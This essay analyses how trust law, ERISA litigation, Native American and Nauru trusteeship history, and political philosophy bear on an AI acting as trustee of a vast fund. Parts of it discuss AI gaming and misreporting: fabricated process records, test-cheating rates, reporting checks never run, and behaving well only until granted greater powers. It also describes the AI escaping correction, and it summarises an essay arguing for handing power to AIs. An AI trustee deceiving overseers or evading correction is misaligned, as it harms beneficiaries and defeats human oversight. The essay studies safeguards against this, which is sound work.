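American courts still disagree about who must prove that a careless pension trustee caused a loss. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025), filed with the Supreme Court in a case against Home Depot, lists five federal appeals courts that put the burden on the trustee and two that leave it with the employees.

Home Depot's employees sued over high fees and poor funds in a plan worth more than $9 billion. The trial judge thought the company might have monitored most of them carelessly, but ruled against the employees without a trial because they couldn't show that any carelessness had caused a loss. The appeals court agreed, dismissing their evidence on the funds as "a few here-and-there years of below-median returns".

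The government had twice told the Supreme Court that trustees should carry the burden of proof. During Tatum's case, the Department of Labor had argued that leaving the burden with employees rewards a trustee already shown to have done wrong. In December 2025, after a change of administration, the government argued the opposite, mainly because people who sue normally have to prove every part of their claim and it found trust law too unsettled to justify an exception. The appeals court had added that pension law already forces trustees to disclose a lot, so they no longer know so much more than the employees.

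Whichever side is right about pensions, the argument from disclosure fails for an AI trustee. Publishing a million pages of analysis doesn't put beneficiaries on an equal footing with the trustee if none of them can follow it. The trustee should therefore bear the burden of proof once someone proves a breach.

Pension law bans certain transactions but allows exemptions. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the trustee must plead and prove that an exemption applies. The same approach would suit the example fund's rule against buying from the developer without approval.

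Another dispute concerns what employees must show before they can see the trustee's documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) explains that the Court agreed in January 2026 to decide, in *Anderson v. Intel*, whether employees who sue over poor returns must first identify a "meaningful benchmark", a comparable investment that did better. PLANADVISER's *Supreme Court to Review Intel 401k Case* reports the employees' argument that this requirement is too strict. ERIC, a lobby group for large employers, joined a brief arguing that without it, people could sue by picking out whichever investments happened to do better.

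Hindsight is a danger in judging a trustee, because in any year some investment will have beaten the fund. But a benchmark test could make an AI trustee almost impossible to challenge, since nothing is comparable to a fund that owns much of the world's shares. The example fund's enforcer should have access to the records without suing first, because they would be better evidence than a comparison of returns.

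A good process can also end a case early. Mondaq's *ERISA Litigation Update* reports that a federal appeals court upheld a pretrial ruling for pension trustees because their process was prudent. This is sensible if the trustees' records accurately show what they did, but an AI could produce flawless records for any decision with almost no effort.

### What beneficiaries are entitled to know

Trustees must keep accounts and let beneficiaries see them, but accounts show where the money went, not why. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), a settlor's daughter thought the trustees were giving her too little and asked for the minutes of their meetings. The Court of Appeal held that trustees need not disclose their reasons for a discretionary decision, or documents that would reveal them, because disclosure might cause family quarrels and people might refuse to serve as trustees if they had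 to defend every choice. The older rule in *Beloved Wilkes* gives trustees another motive for silence, since it lets a court examine any reasons they choose to give.

In *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), the son of a Russian oil executive wanted information about trusts his father had helped to set up. The Privy Council treated disclosure as part of a court's power to supervise trusts. A court can therefore order disclosure even to someone who has only a hope of being paid, and can also refuse it to protect confidential information.

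Some American states let settlors go much further and create "silent" trusts. Delaware allows the terms to keep beneficiaries uninformed for a period, such as until they reach a certain age. South Dakota allows the terms, or a protector, to restrict or remove beneficiaries' right to information. Settlors often want this because they fear that a teenager who knows about a fortune will stop working. Many such trusts name someone else to receive the reports, because nobody can enforce a trust that no outsider knows about.

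None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the example fund. An AI won't refuse to serve because it has to explain itself, and the beneficiaries already know that the fund exists. But the AI will hold private facts about individuals, and some of its plans could move markets if revealed early. The terms could keep the private facts secret permanently and the plans secret for a fixed time, perhaps a year, while giving the enforcer everything immediately.

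#### What a clause cannot remove

In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that excused a trustee from liability for any loss not caused by its "own actual fraud", because the clause left the minimum duty of honesty and good faith in place. Lord Walker pointed out in *Pitt v Holt* that even where such a clause blocks damages, a court can still stop a threatened breach, recover property from those who received it and remove the trustee. He also would not have let the clause in Futter's trusts prevent the court from setting a decision aside.

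Courts can hold human trustees to a minimum standard of honesty because judges have long experience of deciding whether people lied. Proving that an AI meant to deceive might be impossible, so a clause that excused everything except fraud could in practice excuse everything. The terms should ban such clauses and define dishonesty by what the system does, such as reporting a check it never ran.

### When the reviewer can't follow the reasons

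Some of the four questions are still easy to answer when the judge can't understand the AI's reasoning. A clerk can see whether a payment exceeded a cap, or whether the developer received it. Purpose and deliberation are much harder to check. An AI can list every relevant factor without any of them having affected the result, and its written explanation need not describe the computation that produced the decision. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that when people can't understand an agent, safeguards that normally work independently begin to fail together, because they all rely on that understanding.

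How much a weaker reviewer can do therefore depends on the kind of claim the trustee makes.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a weaker reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or calculation | "This schedule never exceeds the spending cap" | Check every step by computer |
| Present fact | "Payments reached 99% of people" | Inspect a random sample |
| Repeated forecast | "Each of these 200 projects has a 30% chance of success" | Compare forecasts with results |
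| One-off forecast | "Returns will be lower for the next thirty years" | Question the assumptions and compare other forecasts |
| Value judgment | "A forest matters more than a larger payment" | Decide who should make the choice |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 shows how much the first kind of check can handle. The version that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Reviewers don't have to read such a proof line by line, but they do need to confirm that the short statement at the top expresses the theorem and that the checking program works properly. An AI trustee could likewise prove that a payment schedule stays within its limits. But the proof would be about a model of the fund. If the model assumed that the fund could always sell its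 bonds at full price, the proof would not cover a crisis in which nobody wanted to buy them.

Forecasts are harder to check. If the AI gives 200 projects a 30% chance of success each and 100 of them succeed, its estimates were clearly too low. But a thirty-year forecast can be tested only once, after the trustee has already acted on it. Results can't settle value judgments, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the gains justified the losses.

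Courts already treat questions of fact and questions of discretion differently. In *Kerr v British Leyland*, a pension trustee rejected a man's disability claim without being properly informed about it, and the court told the trustee to reconsider it. Lord Walker later explained that judges intervene more readily in such a case because whether a man can work is a question of fact.

#### Records that may be false

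Process-based review also assumes that the record is honest. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks least often, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

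Gray Swan measured these rates in tests, so they may not carry over to managing a fund. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a trustee that made 1,000 large decisions a year would cheat on eight of them. An auditor who examined 100 of those decisions at random would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one case of cheating, and examining 300 would raise the chance to about 94%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises cheating on sight, which becomes less likely as the trustee becomes more capable.

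Evidence outside the trustee's control is more useful to an enforcer than the trustee's own account. Banks can confirm payments, and data centre owners can confirm when a calculation ran and how long it took. If the trustee reports that it compared 10,000 alternatives but the computers were idle at the time, the enforcer can tell that the report is false without understanding the finance.

### Four ways to help the weaker side

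A reversed burden of proof makes uncertainty count against the trustee. It works well when the trustee has lost a record or skipped a required step. But it gives a highly persuasive system an opportunity to argue that the lapse made no difference, and the judge may be unable to find the flaw in the argument. The terms should let the trustee meet its burden only with evidence that others can test, such as reruns, outside records and forecasts it published before the decision.

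Rival AI systems can read everything, and a judge can often check a specific error they report without understanding the whole plan. It is harder to interpret a review that reports no errors. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. But if none of them can detect 5% of errors because they learned from similar data, all three will miss at least one in 20. The enforcer can estimate how many errors they all miss by planting known errors in practice files and counting how many the reviewers find. It should also reward reviewers for confirmed errors, so that they gain nothing by agreeing with the trustee.

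Staged powers let the trustee earn more authority. It might begin with decisions of up to $1 billion and move to $10 billion after 3,000 decisions without a serious breach. If those decisions were independent and the reviewers would have noticed any serious breach, they could be about 95% confident that the rate of serious breaches was below 0.1%, but only for decisions of the same kind. An AI that behaves well with $1 billion may behave differently with $1 trillion, particularly if it understands that good behaviour will earn it greater powers.

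The safest choice is to limit the AI to decisions that people can check. It could calculate payments, detect fraud and find cheaper ways to carry out a plan, while people made the forecasts and value judgments. But the AI may forecast much better than people do. If people insisted on choosing the investments of a $100 trillion fund and earned 4% a year when the AI could have earned 5%, the fund would earn $1 trillion less in the first year.

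The case for a strict limit is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse. Shifting the burden of proof to the AI after such a decision would come too late, and a good record on small decisions is little evidence that it will make irreversible ones well. The AI could have more freedom over decisions that people can correct, with rival systems searching for errors and the AI bearing the burden of proof once they find one. It could also make part of an uncheckable plan checkable by stating in advance what should happen within a year if its forecast is right.

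### A checklist for one decision

Suppose the terms set a normal payout of 4% and let the AI choose between 3.5% and 4.5% if it publishes its reasons first. The AI forecasts ten years of lower returns, so it cuts next year's payout to 3.5%. Each person receives $437.50 instead of $500, and the fund keeps $500 billion that it would otherwise have paid out. The enforcer could review the cut as follows.

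1. Check the powers. The rate is within the range, the arithmetic is right, and the AI published its reasons before the cut. At 3.4%, the review could end here, because the cut would be invalid whatever the reasons.
2. Look for a conflict. If the developer's fee is 0.1% of the fund's value, keeping the extra $500 billion earns it another $500 million a year. The special fiduciary should have approved the cut, and the enforcer asks for the approval.
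3. Test the purpose. The enforcer reruns the model with the same evidence but a fixed fee. If it now keeps the payout at 4%, the fee probably influenced the decision.
4. Examine the information. The AI considered the poorest beneficiaries but relied on food prices from two years earlier, before a sharp rise. For someone living on $3 a day, the cut is worth about three weeks' income, so this lapse is serious enough to be a breach.
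5. Confirm the record. Data-centre logs should show that the AI ran the forecasts it describes, and ran them before it announced the cut.
6. Ignore what happened later. If markets rise by 20% the following month, that doesn't prove the forecast was careless. The enforcer compares it with the AI's earlier forecasts and with what rival systems predict from the same evidence.
7. Apply the burden of proof. Because of the outdated prices, the trustee must show that it and a prudent trustee would both have made the same cut with current ones. In 100 reruns with current prices, the model makes the cut 30 times. It *could* have made the same decision, but the trustee has not shown that it *would* have.
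8. Choose the remedy. The court restores the 4% rate and orders the fund to pay each person the missing $62.50, plus what the fund earned on it. After a year at 5%, that comes to $65.63.

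## Checking the terms against the record of trusteeship over peoples

That checklist works only if a court can give the trustee orders and the trustee obeys them. Banks and solicitors obey because the state is stronger than they are, but an AI in charge of $100 trillion might be stronger than anyone who tried to restrain it. The closest evidence about trustees this powerful comes from governments that called themselves trustees or guardians of whole peoples.

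### A guardian with no court above it

In 1828 and 1829, the state of Georgia passed laws that added Cherokee territory to its own counties and annulled Cherokee law. According to the Cherokees' complaint, summarised in the US Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*, the laws also barred Cherokees living there from testifying in Georgia's courts against white people. The United States had guaranteed the Cherokees' land by treaty. When they asked the president to honour the treaties, he answered that he had "no power to protect them against the laws of Georgia".

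The Cherokees then asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice Marshall accepted that they were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself. But he called the tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He therefore concluded that the Cherokees could not bring the case, because they were not a foreign state.

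A court supervises an ordinary ward's guardian, but no court supervised the Cherokees' guardian, so they lacked an outside enforcer. A year later, in a missionary's case, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Federal troops still forced most of the Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died. The example fund's enforcer would therefore need not only the right to sue but also practical power, such as the authority to tell the banks holding the fund's assets to ignore the trustee's instructions.

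### Accounts that nobody could reconstruct

The United States still holds land and money in trust for tribes and individual Native Americans. Most of the individual trusts go back to a policy begun in 1887 that divided reservations into family plots. The government leases the land for drilling, logging or grazing and is supposed to pass the income to the owners. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which does much of this work, reported that the government managed about 56 million acres and more than 100,000 leases. In fiscal 2009, the government collected about $298 million for more than 384,000 individual accounts, an average of roughly $780 each.

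Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker from Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of the account holders. Their central complaint, according to CIRI's *$3.4 billion Indian trust settlement reached*, was that the Interior Department had no accurate record of what had gone into and out of the accounts. According to *Native American Trust Fund Massive Mismanagement* (2016), by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, the lawsuit accused the government of mismanaging more than $100 billion. Whistle-blowers said the department or its representatives had skimmed some of the money or mixed it with general government funds.

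In 2008, Judge James Robertson concluded that the department could not complete a full accounting with the money Congress was willing to provide. After a trial that June, he held the government responsible for about $455 million. An appeals court set that award aside the following year, and the two sides settled for $3.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* reports that $1.4 billion of this was for the account holders and $2 billion was for consolidating land that had ended up with many owners. The settlement became final in November 2012, sixteen years after Cobell sued, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Announces Final Steps on Cobell Litigation and Implementation of Settlement* (2012).

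The $100 billion and the $455 million measure somewhat different things, but the 200-fold gap between them shows how little anyone could prove without accounts. Account holders each received a flat $1,000 for giving up their claim to an accounting, and many received more under a formula. Paying them was hard because the department's records had missing or wrong contact details for many people, or listed them as "whereabouts unknown", according to Top Class Actions' *Indian Trust Class Action Settlement*.

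Courts can resolve doubts against a trustee who keeps poor accounts, but a judge may hesitate to presume that tens of billions of dollars are missing. That is another reason for the standby system to hold a full copy of the example fund's records from the first day.

The account holders also had no way to end the trust or change the trustee. Berger's *Elouise Cobell* quotes Cobell's complaint that the government imposed the system and "we can't fire them". The settlement put a bank in charge of the settlement money, but the Interior Department kept the land and the accounts. Ending the trust could have hurt the owners, because trust status protects their land from forced sale and state property tax. They needed a way to replace the trustee while keeping the trust.

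### A duty only as wide as the treaty

An 1868 treaty established the Navajo Reservation and reserved the water needed for it. The Navajo Nation wanted the government to assess its water needs, make a plan to meet them and possibly build pipelines and wells (ELR, *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*, 2023). The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. It accepted that a trust relationship existed but found nothing in the treaty that required the government to take active steps (Monasterio, *Continuing Challenges in the Wake of the Supreme Court's Arizona v. Navajo*, 2023). Schwabe's *Supreme Court Delivers Landmark Decision on Navajo Water Rights and Trust Obligations* (2023) draws the general rule that the government must "expressly accept" a trust duty before a court will enforce it.

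Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the Navajo were asking for much less. He read their claim as a request for the government to identify the water rights it held for them. A private trustee could hardly refuse such a request for an account.

Unlike the Cherokees, the Navajo had a court that would hear them, but it would enforce only the duties the government had put in writing. In private trust law, by contrast, a trustee's ordinary duties apply unless the terms exclude them. If a court read an AI trustee's terms as narrowly as the Navajo treaty was read, it could treat "for the benefit of humanity" as a statement of good intentions. The terms should therefore state that a trustee's ordinary duties apply to any matter the terms don't cover, including the duty to find out what the trustee holds and for whom.

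### A court that made the government pay

In 1957 the Musqueam band in Vancouver gave up 162 acres of its reserve so that the Canadian government could lease the land to a golf club. The Federal Court of Canada's *Guerin v. The Queen* (1981) describes the transfer as a surrender "in trust" that let the government lease the land on whatever terms it thought appropriate. The government then signed a lease on worse terms than it had discussed with the band, without asking the band to consent to them.

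Officials kept those terms secret for 12 years, according to Indigenous Foundations' *Guerin Case*, until a government employee revealed them to the chief, Delbert Guerin. The band took another five years to find a lawyer who would accept the case. The trial judge awarded the band $10 million, based on its actual loss at the time of the trial. An appeal court reversed the award because it thought the Indian Act gave the government complete discretion over the land, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Guerin Case*.

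The Supreme Court of Canada restored the award in 1984. Justice Dickson, in the leading opinion, reasoned that the government owed a duty because it had discretion, since the band had to rely on the government to make the deal. Because the government had hidden the facts, the Court also rejected the argument that the band had sued too late.

*Guerin* shows that courts can hold a trustee to its duty even when it is much stronger than its beneficiary, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The case concerned one piece of land and one broken promise, a court could estimate the loss, and the government obeyed the judgment. The arrangement lacked a duty to account to the band, starting with giving it a copy of the lease. An employee eventually made up for that, but an AI trustee may have no employees who see what it signs, so its contracts should go to the enforcer automatically.

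A later Canadian case addresses the worry that a strong duty treats beneficiaries as incapable. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *Blueberry River Indian Band v. Canada* reports that in 1995 the Supreme Court held the government liable for selling reserve land without keeping the mineral rights for its former owners. The Court added that the government's duty must respect the bands' authority to make their own decisions.

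### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru is a Pacific island of about eight square miles that once had large deposits of phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed the defeated powers' colonies under mandates, which let other countries govern them on the inhabitants' behalf. Its covenant called the well-being of these peoples "a sacred trust of civilisation". The United Nations later replaced mandates with a similar trusteeship system. Australia, Britain and New Zealand held Nauru jointly under both systems, and Australia ran it.

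The three governments had already agreed in 1919 how to use the phosphate, as the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992) sets out. Their own farmers had priority for the phosphate, at a price close to the cost of production. Any surplus money went into a trust whose beneficiaries were the three governments.

Nauru gave figures for this in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989), which opened its case against Australia at the International Court of Justice. Royalties to the islanders were 0.3% of the value of the exported phosphate in 1922 and averaged about 6% between 1948 and 1965. Nauru estimated that selling below the world price had cost it A$335 million in 1987 money.

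An official defending the arrangement on Nauru told the UN Trusteeship Council that phosphate extraction was never meant to be a profit-making business. That may be true, since the benefit reached the farmers as cheap fertiliser. A rule that only took away the trustees' profits would therefore have recovered little. Nauru lacked a ban on self-dealing, which would have covered the cheap sales. An AI trustee's terms should value anything its developer gets from the fund at the market price, even if the developer's accounts show no profit.

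The UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on Nauru* (1965), by a mission that spent four days on the island, describes people who paid no taxes, had good schools and hospitals, and hardly knew poverty. So a beneficiary's comfort is weak evidence that the trustee is honest, and a fund that reliably paid everyone $625 a year could still be diverting an equal amount.

The Nauruans knew that their phosphate sold for less than the world price, and they asked for royalties of 20 shillings a ton instead of 3 shillings and 8 pence. Australia offered 7 shillings. At a public meeting, someone asked whether the UN mission could overrule the administrator. It could not, because UN bodies could review the administration and make recommendations but could not enforce them. The mission also declined to recommend whether to restore the mined land, since its members were not experts.

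#### Suing after the trust had ended

Nauru became independent in 1968 and bought the phosphate industry. By then miners had worked about a third of the phosphate land, leaving limestone pinnacles 5 to 15 metres high where nobody could farm or build. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia, its former trustee, over the cost of restoring the land. Only states can bring such cases to the International Court of Justice, so Nauruans could not sue there until the trusteeship ended and Nauru became a state.

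Australia argued that the United Nations had released it from responsibility by ending the trusteeship without reserving any claims, and that Nauru had waited too long. In 1992 the Court rejected both arguments and agreed to hear the main claim. It rejected the first on the particular facts of the case, because everyone involved in 1967 had known that the dispute was unresolved. The example fund's terms should therefore say that replacing the trustee never cancels claims over what it did in office.

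The Court never decided whether Australia had breached its duties, because the two countries settled in 1993. Under the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru for the Settlement* (PacLII, 1993), Australia promised A$107 million, including A$50 million spread over twenty years. That was about a third of what Nauru said it had lost from low prices alone. Australia did not accept responsibility for restoring the land, and Nauru gave up all further claims against the three governments.

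### The fund the islanders lost themselves

Nauru's leaders had planned for the day the phosphate ran out. In 1967 Head Chief Hammer DeRoburt told the United Nations that much more of the island's income was going into a long-term fund, so that "future generations would be provided for". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the country's Phosphate Royalties Trust was worth more than A$1.7 billion at its peak. That was about A$170,000 for each of roughly 10,000 people. A 4% annual payout would have given each person about A$6,800 a year.

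Most of the trust's money disappeared. The Cove blames mismanagement, corruption and bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. According to SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation, phosphate prices began to fall in about 1988, and the government drew on the trust instead of cutting its spending to match. Dauvergne, in *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, attributes the country's collapse to a combination of greed, colonial mismanagement and incompetence.

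This is evidence that getting rid of a powerful trustee isn't enough to make people safe. Nauru's own politicians controlled the money, and they failed later Nauruans too. That doesn't mean Australia should have stayed in charge. By June 1964, after 33 million tons of phosphate had been removed, the islanders' long-term fund held just over £919,000, less than seven pence per ton. Both arrangements lacked an enforcer who could stop the people in charge from spending what belonged to later generations. The public also saw little of the later trust's accounts.

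Nauru started a new trust fund in November 2015. IFSWF's *Intergenerational Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of Nauru* describes the fund as run by a committee and meant to provide revenue after 2035. A fixed date is useful because anyone can tell if the government spends the money early.

### How far the comparison goes

These trustees were human, and many were hostile to the people they claimed to protect. They held power through conquest and empire, and Georgia openly wanted the Cherokees' land. An AI trustee would have no farmers of its own to supply, and its developers might succeed in building it to care about its beneficiaries. It could also keep far better accounts than the Interior Department did. The cases are also a biased sample, because trusteeships that caused no dispute rarely reach a court. They therefore can't show how likely an AI trustee is to cheat.

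But some of the failures could have happened without hostility. Neglect and a shortage of money could explain much of the Interior Department's poor record-keeping. A well-meaning trustee can also fail by misunderstanding what people value. In the early 1960s, Australia offered to resettle the Nauruans on Curtis Island, off Queensland, with freehold land, new housing and Australian citizenship, at a cost of about £10 million. The Nauruans refused because they expected to be absorbed into Australia and disappear as a separate people. The UN mission still thought resettlement was a good idea, but the Nauruans were protected because they could say no. A caring AI could misjudge people's interests in the same way if it was better at forecasting their incomes than at understanding why they wanted to stay where they were.

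An AI trustee could be worse in one respect. The Nauruans could see that they were getting a bad deal by comparing their royalties with those on nearby Ocean Island, but an AI trustee may have no peers to compare it with.

The most useful lesson from the record is that once the trustee was in power, the weaker side could usually get a new safeguard only if the trustee agreed. Congress had to authorise the Cobell settlement, and the International Court could hear Nauru's case only because Australia had accepted its jurisdiction. The example fund should therefore have its safeguards in place before it receives any money. Drafters can test each safeguard by asking whether it would still work if the trustee refused to cooperate.

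## Judging whether people remain self-governing

Suppose the example fund has every safeguard proposed so far, and its AI trustee never breaks a rule. Everyone gets their payment, later generations get a fair share, and nobody has a reason to sue. A critic could still object that humanity has become a ward, because people receive what the trustee hands out but direct nothing. Making the trustee wiser or kinder wouldn't change that.

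### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives this objection its main support. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. He calls this power domination. On his account, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. If an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but chooses not to, the worker can speak only because the employer allows it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares this to a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them.

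In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) considers whether people could be free under an AI far more intelligent than they are. Such an AI might only carry out what people had decided, and Sparrow accepts that AI can often be a useful tool for doing so. But Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that could defeat any attempt to limit its power would fail this condition, however carefully it listened to people.

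Luck (2024) disagrees in *Freedom, AI and God*, pointing out that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI would stop the attack, but only if it could act against people's wishes. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible without ruling out justified interference, though he isn't confident that a real AI would interfere only when it should.

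Luck's example supports a power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than a power to manage everyone's resources. The example fund does need one power of this kind, to refuse to carry out a vote to spend later generations' capital, but a court could have the final say.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has a rival theory. As Pettit describes it, Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is being another person's inferior, and only human beings can be superiors in this sense. The objection would then apply to the people who controlled an AI, since the AI itself couldn't subordinate anyone. A fund whose AI secretly takes orders from its developer is therefore wrong under both theories. They differ more over an AI that takes orders from nobody, although Kolodny accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may also be objectionable.

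A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, describes a future in which AIs look after humanity well but keep almost all the universe's resources. It argues that people's decisions could still be their own, just as the laws of physics limit people without coercing them. On Pettit's account the comparison fails, because AIs, unlike the laws of physics, could decide to change the limits they place on people.

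### Why knowing best doesn't give a right to rule

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue, an idea that goes back to Plato. Dahl (1989) sets out the case for guardianship in one chapter of *Democracy and its critics* and criticises it in another. He explains there, and also in an essay on who should control nuclear weapons, that guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to achieve it, and have the will to pursue it.

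Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, summarises three of Dahl's arguments against rule by an elite: ordinary people are as competent as any elite in moral questions, an elite that knew what was right wouldn't do it unless the people controlled it, and only the people can decide who counts as an elite. Shaveko rejects all three, arguing that governing takes abilities and virtues that some people have more of than others.

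AI weakens Dahl's case on one point, because a very capable system might know how to cure a disease or prevent a recession when no human group does. That wouldn't show that it knew how much comfort people today should give up for people in 2200, or that it would behave well once nobody could control it.

Another philosopher, David Estlund, argues that even experts who really do know best don't thereby have the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate over whether educated people should get extra votes, argues that experts can't claim authority if some reasonable citizens could doubt their expertise. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason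 than "because there are more of us". He suspects that Estlund's condition nearly assumes the democracy it is supposed to defend.

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to power over others. His example, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, is a nutritionist who has no right to force anyone onto a diet, however good it would be for them. Brennan instead argues that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others. Even if he is right, his argument is a reason to limit what voters can do to each other, and it doesn't show that an AI should rule them.

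Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* offers a condition that is easier to apply. Obeying an expert can make sense when it makes up for a person's own unreliability, but only if deciding to obey doesn't raise much the same problems. Someone who can't forecast exchange rates can sensibly follow an adviser with a long public record of good forecasts. But if judging that record takes as much skill as forecasting, following the adviser doesn't solve the problem. Drafters can apply this condition separately to each kind of decision they plan to give the AI.

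### Government as a trust

A long tradition describes government as a trust, which suggests that people can be beneficiaries without becoming wards. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke called lawmaking "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". In Locke's account, the people kept the power to remove a legislature that betrayed its trust, and "the people shall be judge" of whether it had done so.

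The legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent developed a modern version in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011). In this theory, as Rost summarises it, a state's authority comes from its fiduciary relationship with its people and doesn't depend on their consent or its superior knowledge. Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle later extended the theory to international law. They argue that a state acting as a fiduciary must not dominate its people or treat them as mere instruments.

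The theory seems to allow an AI trustee because people don't have to choose their fiduciary. But Rost points out that the relationship must remain revocable and that the beneficiaries must be able to assess the fiduciary's performance. Both conditions are threatened if the AI is far more capable than the beneficiaries. Locke's version has the same difficulty, since the people can judge a legislature only if they can find out what it did and what else it could have done.

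Seth Davis, an American legal scholar, criticised the comparison between government and private trusteeship in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014). A private trustee serves particular people or a limited purpose, so a court can usually tell what loyalty requires. Officials serve a public that disagrees about what government should do. A judge who enforced a duty of loyalty to the public would therefore have to make political decisions about what the public's interest was.

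Davis's criticism applies even more strongly to a trustee for all humanity, whose purpose would be as hard to enforce as the bishop's "benevolence and liberality". The governments that called themselves trustees of the Cherokees and the Nauruans also show how easily the word "trustee" can make rule without consent look respectable. It is therefore safer to use trust law to control how an AI manages property than to justify an AI government.

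### Six tests of an AI with public authority

Rost's paper, published in April 2026, tests a more modest proposal than AI government. A highly capable AI would have authority over one defined area, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions would keep all other powers, could override the AI or end its role, and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. The table shows how the proposal performs on six tests.

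| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for decisions that bind them? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and control the AI? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does the AI act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government continue if the AI breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |
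| Accountability | Must the AI explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the AI or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The legitimacy result depends on a distinction between two reasons people might not understand a decision. They may lack the tools to see how the AI reached it, a problem engineers might fix, or they may see every step and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Rost expects the second problem because the AI's advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

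In theories of non-domination, the usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, for example by replacing its officials. Rost argues that this doesn't work when the domination comes from a gap in ability between the decision-maker and the people it governs. Pettit's theory requires that people be able to contest decisions, but it has no account of what that means when the decision-maker can outthink everyone who contests them.

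Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so one could object that an AI nobody can understand was always going to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability because legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leaders. The mixed results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but they are a weaker defence of using the tests on an AI, because a system defined as beyond understanding will fail any test that requires understanding it. Rost partly accepts this and says that some of the failures may reveal limits in democratic theory.

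The results also depend on one AI making decisions that people can't assess. Rost acknowledges that several AIs checking each other might do better, and suggests restricting an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes. In the example fund, people could judge how payments are sent out, but not a thirty-year forecast.

### The case for handing over most decisions

Some people think that keeping humans in charge is more dangerous than handing control to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes this case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, much better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to cope with rapid change. It also argues that these AIs should keep revising their values through moral argument, because almost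 every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, and ours probably does too.

The essay proposes handing over power to future AIs, not today's systems. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, have stable preferences, and are good at philosophy. The AIs should also be willing to change their values, intelligent enough for the decisions they would take on, and tested on less important decisions first.

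The essay objects to the alternative of letting AIs advise while people decide. It argues that people would ignore the most valuable advice, since those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop. It compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so the comparison works better for decisions where the goal is shared, such as how to buy bonds cheaply. If an AI recommends a smaller payment so that the fund can protect more forests, the beneficiaries may disagree about the goal as well as the method.

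The essay's strongest argument concerns digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. They might eventually vastly outnumber humans, and humans might neglect them as they have neglected others. In the example fund, admitting 8 billion digital minds as equal beneficiaries would cut each payment from $500 to $250, so existing beneficiaries would have a reason to vote no regardless of the evidence. An AI trustee would have the opposite conflict of interest, because it might be ruling on beings like itself. The decision therefore needs an independent body that hears both sides.

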